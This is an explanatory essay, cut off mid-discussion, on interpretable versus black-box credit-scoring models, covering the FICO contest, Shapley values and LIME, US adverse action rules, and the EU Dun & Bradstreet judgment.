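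Duke's lead over the black boxes is too small to mean much. Chen and colleagues tested each model on ten separate portions of the data, and Duke's accuracy varied between portions with a standard deviation of two percentage points, so it is safer to conclude only that Duke's model was no worse. They also ran most models twice, once on the original variables and once on variables already cut into steps, and these fuller results suggest why the models tied.

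| AUC | Original variables | Variables in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Duke's model with one layer | – | 0.805 |
| Duke's model with two layers | – | 0.806 |

Preparing the data mattered more than choosing the algorithm. Once the variables were divided into steps, even plain logistic regression, which simply adds up weighted inputs, matched the accuracy of the boosted trees. The second layer of Duke's model hardly changed its accuracy, but it lets readers look at ten small risks instead of one long list of points.

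A later benchmark makes it less likely that the Duke team, which had a stake in the result, failed to get the best performance from the black boxes. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets. It tuned most of the models heavily and developed many of the implementations in dialogue with the models' own developers. One of the datasets, HELOC (the usual abbreviation for a home equity line of credit), is apparently the contest's data. On it, the two leading kinds of boosted trees reached an AUC of 0.799 and 0.797, and the Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model that people can read as a set of curves, reached 0.799. Several teams using different methods have ended up at about 0.80, which may be close to the limit of what these 23 variables can predict.

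### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin uses the contest to support the broader position that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model would do as well. If interpretability does not usually require giving up accuracy, there is little reason to accept post-hoc explanations that cannot be fully faithful to the model.

Rudin limits the claim about accuracy mainly to structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning. On such data, Rudin argues, being able to read a model often improves accuracy. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The researchers made much larger gains by reading their models and fixing the errors and false assumptions they noticed in the data. A chart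 like DARPA's compares algorithms on fixed data, so it leaves out that step. It may also compare a decision tree method from 1984 with the latest neural networks, which shows little about what a modern interpretable model can do.

Complex models also fail in ways that accuracy on test data doesn't measure. According to Rudin's slides, clerks enter 137 factors by hand for each score from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. If they mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in a survey is 1 − 0.99¹³⁷, or about 75%. Glenn Rodriguez was denied parole because of a miscalculated score. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS did, and a prisoner could check them in seconds. A judge reading those rules would also notice that they leave out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS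 leaves it out too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

Rudin therefore suggests putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to use a black box. For certain high-stakes decisions, the law would forbid black boxes when an interpretable model performs just as well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

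The strong version has a gap because nobody can prove that no interpretable model exists. A company can only show that it looked for one, and it has an incentive not to look hard. The strong version also leaves open how close "the same performance" has to be. The weaker version avoids both problems, since a regulator can check a reported comparison and decide whether the difference justifies the black box. It would work best if someone other than the seller built the interpretable model.

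### Why a simple model might exist at all

The contest could have been a lucky case. Rudin's reason for expecting others like it is the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For a given dataset, the Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

R(ε) = all models f with error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε,

where ε is the loss of accuracy one is willing to call negligible.

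Rudin's argument starts from the fact that data are finite and often noisy, so they cannot identify one model as the right one. With 1,000 test applicants and an accuracy near 73%, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points (one standard error), so models that differ by less than that are hard to tell apart. There may be many such models. When neural networks, boosted trees and logistic regression all score about the same on a dataset, as they did on FICO's, that suggests the set of about equally accurate models is large and varied. Rudin argues that such a set probably includes some models that a simpler function can approximate well. The simpler function would be nearly as accurate, so it would belong to the set too.

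The last step of the argument is only probable, because a large set of accurate models may not include a simple one. Thousands of different neural networks may recognise birds equally well while no short formula over pixels comes close to their accuracy. The argument explains why accurate simple models so often exist for noisy tabular data and gives developers a reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one.

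Models with the same accuracy can disagree about individual applicants. Two models that are each right 73% of the time could in principle disagree about 54% of applicants, if they never made a mistake on the same person. Real models disagree far less, but some applicants will still get a loan under one and not the other. With an interpretable model, a refused applicant can learn the true reasons for the decision, but an equally good model might have approved the loan. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes the most sense to them. Experts who do so should be ready to defend their choice to the people it excludes.

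### What an interpretable model costs

Someone has to decide what "interpretable" means for the task and build that into the model. The Duke team grouped the variables by hand, and FICO specified which of them may push the risk in only one direction. Using rules or whole-number points also makes the mathematics harder, because the algorithm must search through separate combinations instead of improving the model a little at a time. Rudin describes a medical collaborator who spent months trying to build a points score by adding and dropping variables and rounding the results. Specialised software can now solve many such problems in minutes, and found the best short rule list for the Florida data in under a minute, but many organisations employ nobody trained to use it.

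For a bank that makes thousands of decisions with one model, a few months of an analyst's time is a small expense. Lost revenue is harder to overcome, because a vendor that charges for each prediction cannot easily keep charging for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin proposes paying the developer a lump sum and publishing the model, which might appeal more to universities and charities than to companies.

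### Have foundation models reopened the gap?

Since the contest, researchers have developed a new kind of black-box model for tables. A tabular foundation model is trained once on an enormous number of tables, most of them artificial. A lender then gives it a table of past loans and a new applicant's details, and it predicts the outcome without being fitted to the lender's data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loans. The foundation model TabPFN-3 came first on average, ahead of CatBoost, the best of the boosted-tree methods.

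| AUC | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 datasets | 0.764 | 0.750 | 0.715 |
| Only 750 loans available (9 datasets) | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 15% of borrowers default (6 datasets) | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default (same 6) | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

The new models' lead over CatBoost is small. According to the study's analysis, there is a 43% chance that the two are equal for practical purposes, meaning within 0.01 of each other. The lead grows when there are few loans or few defaults, and the new models' opacity is easiest to justify in those cases.

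The gap to logistic regression, nearly 0.05, looks more serious for Rudin's argument, but Baesens and colleagues did not cut its variables into steps or test a modern additive model. On FICO's data, cutting the variables into steps raised logistic regression by 0.03. A similar gain in their comparison would close more than half the gap, but that is a guess until someone runs the test.

Besides ranking borrowers by risk, a lender has to estimate how many will default. TabPFN-3 underestimated the overall default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by less than 0.1. A bank that used TabPFN-3 to decide how much money to hold against losses would have to correct its estimates first.

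Results outside credit are harder to dismiss. TabArena rates models with Elo scores, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of doing better on a given dataset. In the November leaderboard that *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces, a foundation model called Kumo-Tabular has 1,957 points and the best version of CatBoost has 1,169. Elo scores don't measure the size of a win, but the leaderboard also estimates how much error one could remove by switching from a model to the best method for each dataset. That figure is 4% for Kumo-Tabular and 21% for CatBoost. "Most algorithms perform about the same" was a fair summary of results on tabular data in 2018, but it no longer holds as a general rule.

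A simple model may still match a complex one on many single datasets, including FICO's HELOC. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) confirms that HELOC is still among TabArena's 51 datasets. In the 2025 results, an earlier foundation model, TabDPT, scored 0.794 on HELOC, slightly below the readable Explainable Boosting Machine. A lender can't tell from a leaderboard which kind of model will do better on its own loans, and has to try both.

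Foundation models are also harder to explain than the black boxes of 2018. Their predictions depend on both the lender's past loans and what the network learned earlier from artificial tables. Baesens and colleagues leave open whether feature attributions would stay the same if the lender supplied different past loans, and whether they would reflect the lender's own data at all. If the attributions did change, an applicant could get a different reason for the same refusal because the lender had updated its table of past loans.

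### Images and language

The argument from meaningful variables does not apply to photographs, because a single pixel has no meaning on its own. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on images and tries to make part of the network readable. In one design, a network for identifying birds learns typical parts of each species, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, from its training pictures. It compares parts of a new picture with these prototypes and adds up the similarities to identify the bird. Another design, described in Rudin's slides, uses labelled examples of concepts such as "bed" or "airplane" to align directions inside a network with those concepts. Rudin reports that both are about as accurate as ordinary networks, although the first is harder to train.

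These models are interpretable in a weaker sense than a scorecard. A reader can see which two heads the network matched and how much the match counted, but not why the layers below represent those heads as similar. Even this partial explanation is better than a heat map made afterwards, because the similarities determine the network's answer.

Making language models readable requires a much larger sacrifice. In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) gave each word a fixed set of "sense" vectors and made the model predict the next word from a weighted sum of them, so that editing a sense has a fairly predictable effect. Their model needed 170 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to match an ordinary one with 124 million, and a separate, opaque network still computed the weights in the sum.

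In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all connections fixed at zero, hoping the remaining ones would be easier to follow than those of an ordinary network that researchers try to reverse-engineer after training. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark that opened it, they could isolate the few parts responsible, known as a circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of active connections, while the models behind chatbots have billions.

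## Refused credit in the United States: reasons from complex models

A US lender must tell refused applicants why it refused them, whichever kind of model it uses. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Congress added this duty in 1976, long before lenders took up machine learning. In Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation (1983), a federal appeals court explained that the duty is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders give reasons, and to help applicants correct a mistake or improve their credit.

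Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of it, publishes official interpretations, including *Comment for 1002.9*, which covers refusals. A lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must send an adverse action notice that either states the specific reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

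The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must include every principal reason, even one that looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The regulation does not set a number of reasons, though the CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help. Because the lender must name the factors accurately but need not explain their effect, the duty is easier to meet with a complex model than it first appears.

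The reasons must also explain the decision, and even a perfect explanation of the model may not do that. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If a fixed rule excludes everyone with a recent bankruptcy, the lender must give the bankruptcy as the reason.

### No exception for complexity

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (Circular 2022-03, May 2022) states that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify any. A lender cannot use its lack of understanding of its own model as a defence, and may not use a model that prevents it from giving accurate reasons. A footnote adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to validate them, which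 "may not be possible with less interpretable models."

In September 2023, a second circular covered the checklist of common reasons on the regulation's sample forms. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), the agency warned that ticking a box satisfies the law only if the box gives the specific, principal reason.

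CFPB examiners then looked at how car lenders chose the reasons they gave for refusing credit. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), published that January, describes scoring models that sometimes had more than a thousand input variables. The lenders had not checked that their way of selecting reasons produced accurate results, so the problem was partly neglect, whatever the limits of the available methods. Examiners told the lenders to test and validate their selection methods, and the lenders responded with new procedures and reports on their validation work.

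On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars on refused credit, among 67 guidance documents listed in the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives three reasons. The agency now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It is cutting back enforcement to what statutes require, so it has less use for guidance. It also believes that nobody was entitled to rely on the documents, because they were never binding. The agency says many of the documents misread the statutes, and gives an example about fees for account information, but it does not make this criticism of either circular.

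The withdrawal could not repeal the duty, because the circulars had not created it. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes them as statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on anyone outside the agency. ECOA, Regulation B and the official interpretations still bind lenders. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can enforce consumer credit law, and applicants can sue. Lenders no longer face an explicit federal demand to validate post-hoc explanations. The reasons they give must still be accurate, though, and it is hard to see how a lender could know that they were without checking them.

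*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade article, suggests that the CFPB has since reversed course. It reports that the agency issued a "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May 2026, with the same content as Circular 2022-03. The number is probably a misprint for 2022-03. The CFPB's *Recent updates* page listed no such document as of early December 2026, and a new circular that added to lenders' work would contradict the agency's policy on guidance. However, the page mostly lists press releases and reports, so it might omit a circular, and a misprinted number would not explain the precise date. The legal position is the same either way, because a circular imposes no duties of its own.

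### From a score to a short list of reasons

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), part of a study for the nonprofit FinRegLab, describes the two steps lenders take to produce a notice. The lender first identifies which inputs drove the model's prediction for the applicant, then translates them into standard phrases, known as reason codes, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

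The first step is always to compare the applicant with other people, and the lender has to choose which people. An income of $40,000, for example, is low or high only relative to other people's incomes. Under the CFPB's interpretations, a lender using a scoring system can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed. The lender can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

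The choice can change the reasons. In this invented scorecard the pass mark is 60 points, and the applicant has 42.

| Factor | Applicant | All applicants (average) | Shortfall | Just passed (average) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 20 | 8 | 22 | 10 |
| Card balances | 20 | 25 | 5 | 24 | 4 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 42 | 70 | 28 | 61 | 19 |

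This person's main problem is a short credit history when compared with all applicants, but income when compared with those who barely passed. Both answers are lawful and accurate. The scorecard is completely transparent, so the ambiguity comes from the choice of comparison rather than from a black-box model.

The second step loses information because a complex model may use several hundred variables, and the lender has to reduce their effects to about four phrases. Regulation B's commentary doesn't let the lender choose the nearest phrase on the sample form if that phrase does not describe the factor the lender used. The commentary remained in force after the circulars were withdrawn.

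### Shapley values

A scorecard gives each factor its own points, so anyone can work out by subtraction how much each factor lowered an applicant's score. In a boosted-tree model or a neural network, the effect of one input depends on the others. High debt may matter much less for someone with a large income than for someone without one. A lender therefore needs a rule for dividing the score among the inputs.

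The most common rule comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of a team among players who contribute different amounts. In credit scoring, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's score and the average score. Suppose the model has n inputs, which together form the set N. For any group of inputs S, let v(S) be the score we would expect if we knew only the applicant's values for the inputs in S. The Shapley value of input i is

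φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. The second bracket is the change in the expected score when we learn input i after already knowing S. The first bracket is a weight: the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The formula thus reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes.

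A model might have two inputs, income and debt, and an average score of 50. Knowing only the applicant's income lowers the expected score to 40, and knowing only the debt lowers it to 30. When both are known, the score is 10.

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 50 → 40, or −10 | 40 → 10, or −30 |
| Debt first, then income | 30 → 10, or −20 | 50 → 30, or −20 |
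| Average (Shapley value) | −15 | −25 |

Debt is the main reason. The two values add up to −40, which is the full drop in the score from 50 to 10. If income and debt acted separately, low income would have lowered the score by 10 and high debt by 20, leaving it at 20. The further 10-point drop comes from having low income and high debt together, and the formula splits it equally between the two.

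For an additive scorecard, a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the group's average points, when averages are taken over the same comparison group. The CFPB already accepts this subtraction. Shapley values extend it to models that don't assign points, which is a good argument for their legal standing.

The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of inputs. Two inputs have four possible groups, the 23 variables in FICO's contest have more than eight million, and several hundred variables have more than any computer could work through. Lenders therefore use software that estimates the values or uses the structure of a particular kind of model to shorten the calculation. The best-known package is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017.

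Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025), a white paper from a company that sells lending software, maintains that Shapley-based methods are not based on approximations of the model. This contradicts the CFPB's footnote and has some merit, because a Shapley value is an exact property of the model and the comparison group, defined without a simplified copy of the model. But the number that a lender obtains is usually an estimate, and the list of reasons it sends out is a much shorter summary, so the lender still has to validate its notices.

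### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, does use a simplified copy of the model, but only for cases close to the applicant's. It works in four steps:

1. Make up a large number of artificial applicants by varying the real one's details.
2. Run all of them through the lender's model and record the scores.
3. Give each artificial applicant a weight, which is larger the more closely they resemble the real one.
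4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to those scores, and read the importance of each input from it.

LIME relies on the idea that even a very curved surface looks nearly flat from close up. It reports how well the simple model fits, so a lender can see when the surface isn't flat enough. The user has to decide what counts as close, and because the artificial applicants are generated at random, running the method twice can produce somewhat different answers.

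LIME and Shapley values can give different reasons for the same refusal. Suppose a model gives the same low score to everyone who owes more than $20,000 on credit cards, and an applicant owes $40,000. Owing slightly more or less would not change the applicant's score, so LIME will give card debt little weight if it looks only at close neighbours. A Shapley calculation compares the applicant with people who mostly owe far less, so it will probably rank card debt first. The Shapley result is more useful for an adverse action notice because the debt did lead to the refusal. Neither method shows how much the applicant would need to repay, which requires a counterfactual explanation.

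### Why the answer depends on choices

The starting average of 50 in the example depends on the comparison group, as the shortfalls on the scorecard did. A lender that starts from applicants who just passed will get different Shapley values and sometimes a different main reason. Regulation B permits either group, but a lender that picked the group separately for each applicant could hide a reason it preferred not to give.

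A less obvious choice is how the software fills in an input it treats as "unknown". It can use values from randomly chosen people, or from people who resemble the applicant on the known inputs. The results differ when inputs are correlated. Suppose a model receives income and debt but ignores income, and people with low incomes tend to have high debts. Only the second method can then list income as a reason for a refusal.

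| Expected score | Fill in from anyone | Fill in from similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 50 | 50 |
| Only income known | 50 | 40 |
| Only debt known | 10 | 10 |
| Both known | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley value of income | 0 | −5 |
| Shapley value of debt | −40 | −35 |

The right-hand column attributes part of the refusal to income because income helps predict the applicant's debt, although the model never uses income. A notice that listed income would name a factor the lender did not score, which Regulation B forbids. The left-hand method seems legally safer because it cannot attribute the refusal to an input that the model ignores. However, it fills gaps with values from any applicant, which produces impossible combinations, such as no credit cards and a large card balance, and the model's outputs for these may mean very little.

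Complex models can also hide a reason by splitting it across correlated inputs. A simple model might have one variable for late mortgage payments, where a complex one has separate variables for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. If each of these lowers the applicant's score by 8 points and low income lowers it by 12, income ranks as the main reason, even though late payments lower the score by 24 points in total. Lenders can fix this by adding up the effects of related variables before ranking them. Many already do so with older scoring models, according to Blattner and Spiess.

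### Disagreement, manipulation and a proof

The many methods for explaining a model often give different reasons for the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement. Examples included two methods naming different top inputs, ranking them differently, or differing on whether an input helped or harmed. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. Practitioners had no principled way to resolve it, and many chose a method they liked. A lender that does this may be unable to defend its reasons if a refused applicant's lawyer runs another method and gets different ones.

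Two methods can disagree without either being wrong if they answer different questions, as in the example of the $40,000 card debt. Disagreement is worrying when both are meant to answer the same question, because at least one of them must then be wrong.

A dishonest lender could also exploit these methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated the attack that Phillips and colleagues describe, in which a model behaves differently on artificial test cases. Their models discriminated against real people, while the explanations pointed to harmless factors. The attack takes deliberate effort, so it is weak evidence about ordinary lenders. But an examiner who suspects discrimination cannot rely on an explanation method alone, and should also look at how the model treats real applicants.

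*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that some attribution methods, including Shapley values, may do no better than random guessing at telling how a model's output would respond to a change in an input. The proof applies to models that can take a wide enough variety of shapes, as neural networks can, and to methods with two properties. The values must add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average, and the values for the sum of two models must equal the sum of the values for each.

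A refused applicant cannot tell from Shapley values alone whether a small pay rise would raise their score. Suppose a model's only input is income, the average score is 50 and the applicant's score is 30. The Shapley value of income must be −20, because Shapley values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average. It is −20 whether the score rises steadily with income or falls further before rising, in which case a small pay rise would lower the applicant's score.

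Lenders can avoid the worst of this by requiring the model to be monotonic, as FICO did for several variables in its contest. A higher income then never lowers the score, so the second case can't arise, though the size of any improvement remains unknown. Bilodeau and colleagues also point to the more direct solution of changing an input and running the model again to see the effect.

The proof has limited bearing on the legal duty. A notice has to state which factors counted against the applicant, but Regulation B does not require a lender to predict what would happen if those factors changed. This lets down the applicants Congress hoped to educate, who will naturally read "card balances" as advice to pay off their cards.

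### Testing the tools on 3,000 refusals

These results show what can go wrong but not how often it does in lending. Blattner and Spiess tested that with tools that companies were selling, and at the time they knew of no other public, independent evaluation of this kind. Seven companies took part in the wider study, including Zest AI, H2O.ai and Fiddler, and the researchers added their own versions of SHAP and LIME. The funders included JPMorgan Chase and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth.

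The researchers built models from a large US credit bureau's records for 2009 to 2017. The simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, each used few inputs. The complex ones, boosted trees and a larger neural network, used hundreds. The complex models were somewhat more accurate, with an AUC of 0.871 for the boosted trees against 0.820 for the logistic regression. The researchers then chose 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10%, treated them as refused, and used each tool to identify the four main drivers of each refusal.

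Nobody knows the true drivers of a decision by a model with hundreds of inputs, so the researchers tested the answers indirectly, in two ways. In the first test, they looked for another real applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named drivers. If those drivers explain the refusal, the model should refuse that applicant too. In the second, they improved the four drivers as far as the data allowed and checked how much the predicted risk fell. Both tests compared the named drivers with four inputs chosen at random.

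| | Complex models: lookalikes approved | Complex models: approved after improvement | Logistic regression: lookalikes approved | Logistic regression: approved after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by harm to the applicant | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Four random inputs | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

The difference is large for complex models. When a SHAP-based tool ranked inputs by how much they raised the applicant's risk, the model approved only 4% of the lookalikes. Improving the drivers the tool identified also lowered the risk more than improving the inputs most closely correlated with them, so these tools could usually distinguish a driver from a near-duplicate. LIME was little better than chance, and improving the inputs it selected slightly raised the predicted risk on average.

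Part of the difference arose because two of the SHAP-based answers ranked inputs by the size of their effect and ignored its direction, so they could list a factor that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. With these answers, the model approved 15% to 24% of the lookalikes. Their creators had started from the same SHAP software as the successful tools but made this mistake at the last step. Validation should catch this sort of mistake, which suggests that the CFPB's examiners were right to ask car lenders for validation.

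The results for the logistic regression are less clear, because SHAP did better with lookalikes but LIME did better after improvements. LIME's simple local copy probably works well for this model because the model is itself close to a weighted sum. The SHAP-based tools also varied more among themselves, with 3% to 17% of lookalikes approved.

The tools that did well in these tests mostly agreed with each other, especially after the researchers grouped related inputs. Lenders may therefore be able to avoid much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found by discarding the weak tools and reporting "late mortgage payments" as one reason instead of three. However, agreement among the successful tools doesn't prove that they are accurate, because they all used a version of SHAP and could share its errors.

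The lookalike test is also limited, because a tool could pass it by naming an input that only correlates with the real driver. People who match on four inputs tend to match on whatever correlates with them. The second test is harder to pass that way, and even the best tools had modest effects in it. After all four drivers improved, the complex models still refused about 87% of the applicants. Some applicants had started far above the threshold, and in a model with hundreds of inputs, even the four largest drivers can account for only a small part of a refusal.

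Blattner and Spiess also asked companies for a realistic route to approval within a year. For complex models, the suggested changes often failed to reverse the decision unless the applicant made many changes or impractically large ones. The researchers attribute this more to the complexity of the world than to a fault in the tools, and point out that simple models leave out many real ways to become creditworthy.

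The study did not cover the notice itself. The credit bureau had masked some of the input names to protect its data, so the companies could not translate drivers into reason codes, and how much information that step loses has not been measured. Lenders' own models also go through more testing than the researchers' models did. The study predates the tabular foundation models that now compete with boosted trees, so it did not test the tools on them.

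### Naming a cause and removing it

The notice requirement can discourage discrimination only if someone can act on what an explanation reveals. In a test reported in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), a shorter paper from the same project, two companies identified the inputs most responsible for differences between groups of applicants and recommended dropping them. The resulting models were no less discriminatory and often much less accurate. Other inputs were correlated with the dropped ones, which probably let the models recover the same information.

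Automated searches did much better. They generated many alternative models, so lenders could choose among different balances of fairness and accuracy. The CFPB reported similar success with credit card lenders. Its examiners used open-source software to find alternatives to most of the models they reviewed, and these alternatives appeared to reduce racial disparities substantially while predicting about as well. In this case, knowing which input was responsible contributed little to correcting the model. Measuring the outcome and searching for a better model worked, and neither step required a faithful explanation.

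Federal pressure to make such searches has since fallen. In a 2026 rule, the CFPB concluded that ECOA does not cover policies that unintentionally harm one group disproportionately (KPMG, *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Other laws that cover such harm, including the Fair Housing Act and state laws, remain in force.

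### When an approximate explanation is good enough

A notice can be legally adequate even if the explanation behind it is approximate. The lender must name the principal reasons but not their sizes, so an error matters only if it changes the list. Suppose the four largest contributions to a refusal are −25, −15, −12 and −10 points, and the fifth is −3. An error of two points in each would leave the same four reasons. But if the fourth, fifth and sixth contributions were −5.1, −5.0 and −4.9, the same error could easily replace the fourth reason with another.

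A lender can test whether its reasons are stable by repeating the estimate with a new random sample, grouping related inputs, and seeing whether the same reasons still rank highest. If they change from one run to the next, the method is too imprecise for that applicant. It is not an error if the reasons change only when the lender switches between the two comparison groups that Regulation B permits, because the regulation accepts both answers. The lender can't justify citing a factor that the model did not use or that helped the applicant.

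Neither Regulation B nor the withdrawn circulars set a numerical standard of accuracy. The FinRegLab results suggest that lenders can produce sound reasons from a complex model, but not with every tool. These results are averages, while a lender owes accurate reasons to each applicant. A good average shows that the lender chose its method with care, but some of its notices may still be wrong. An interpretable model removes the estimation error, though the lender would still have to choose a comparison group and word the reasons clearly.

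An applicant whose notice says "late payments" can check the credit report for a late payment recorded by mistake, but cannot tell whether late payments were the main reason for the refusal without access to the model. Examiners can get that access, which is how they found the problem at the car lenders. The CFPB has since narrowed its enforcement, and in May 2026 it began removing its published examination reports from its website, according to the compliance company Ncontracts. The accuracy of notices now depends more on lenders testing their own methods, and on state officials or courts asking to see the results.

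## Refused credit in Europe: the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The European Union's main rules on explaining automated decisions are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and covers all kinds of personal data. A refused applicant in the US receives a notice automatically, but a person relying on the GDPR usually has to know that an automated decision took place and ask about it. Article 15(1)(h) then entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant an explanation of the decision. The EU's highest court settled much of the argument on 27 February 2025, in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract.

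### A phone contract and a trade secret

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract to a woman known in the case as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit too low. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, recounts her attempts to find out why. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret freed it from telling her anything more, and lost in October 2019. CK had learned only that the calculation gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her, and the judges found that this did not explain her score.

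CK had won, but Dun & Bradstreet gave her no further information, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court now had to work out exactly what the company owed her, and it appointed an expert, who listed four things:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
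- the mathematical formula;
- the value the company had given her on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to see the scores that the same calculation had produced over a year, so that she could check the explanation against them. She had good reason to check, because the information Dun & Bradstreet had sent her showed that she had very good credit, while the assessment that led the operator to refuse her a contract implied that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month. The company seemed to have explained a different result from the one the operator used.

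### What the Court required

The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (the EU Court), which interprets EU law for national courts. The EU Court held that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The word "actually" in effect makes faithfulness a legal requirement, because a plausible account of a different calculation would not describe the procedure that was applied.

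The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. Sending someone a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, because most people could not understand either. This substantially weakens the expert's list, which had treated the formula as part of the minimum. A model's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. The CFPB took the same position in the circular it later withdrew.

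The EU Court derived all this from the purpose of the right. Where the GDPR permits a fully automated decision because of a contract or the person's consent, Article 22(3) lets that person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. People can do little with these rights if they don't know why the decision went against them. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how it had reached the actual assessment, including why it differed from the favourable result it had sent CK.

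A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The EU Court held that the GDPR prohibits laws like Austria's, which as a rule denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

The judgment is weaker on verification. The Vienna court asked whether people must be able to check that the explanation is true. The EU Court replied that people can check whether their personal data are correct, but it did not give them a way to test the explanation. If a company claims secrecy, judges or officials will see the underlying information. If it instead sends a clear and convincing but false explanation, nobody may check it unless the person complains and the authority investigates.

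### Did the right exist before?

The GDPR mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out. Recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, help courts interpret the law but create no rights of their own.

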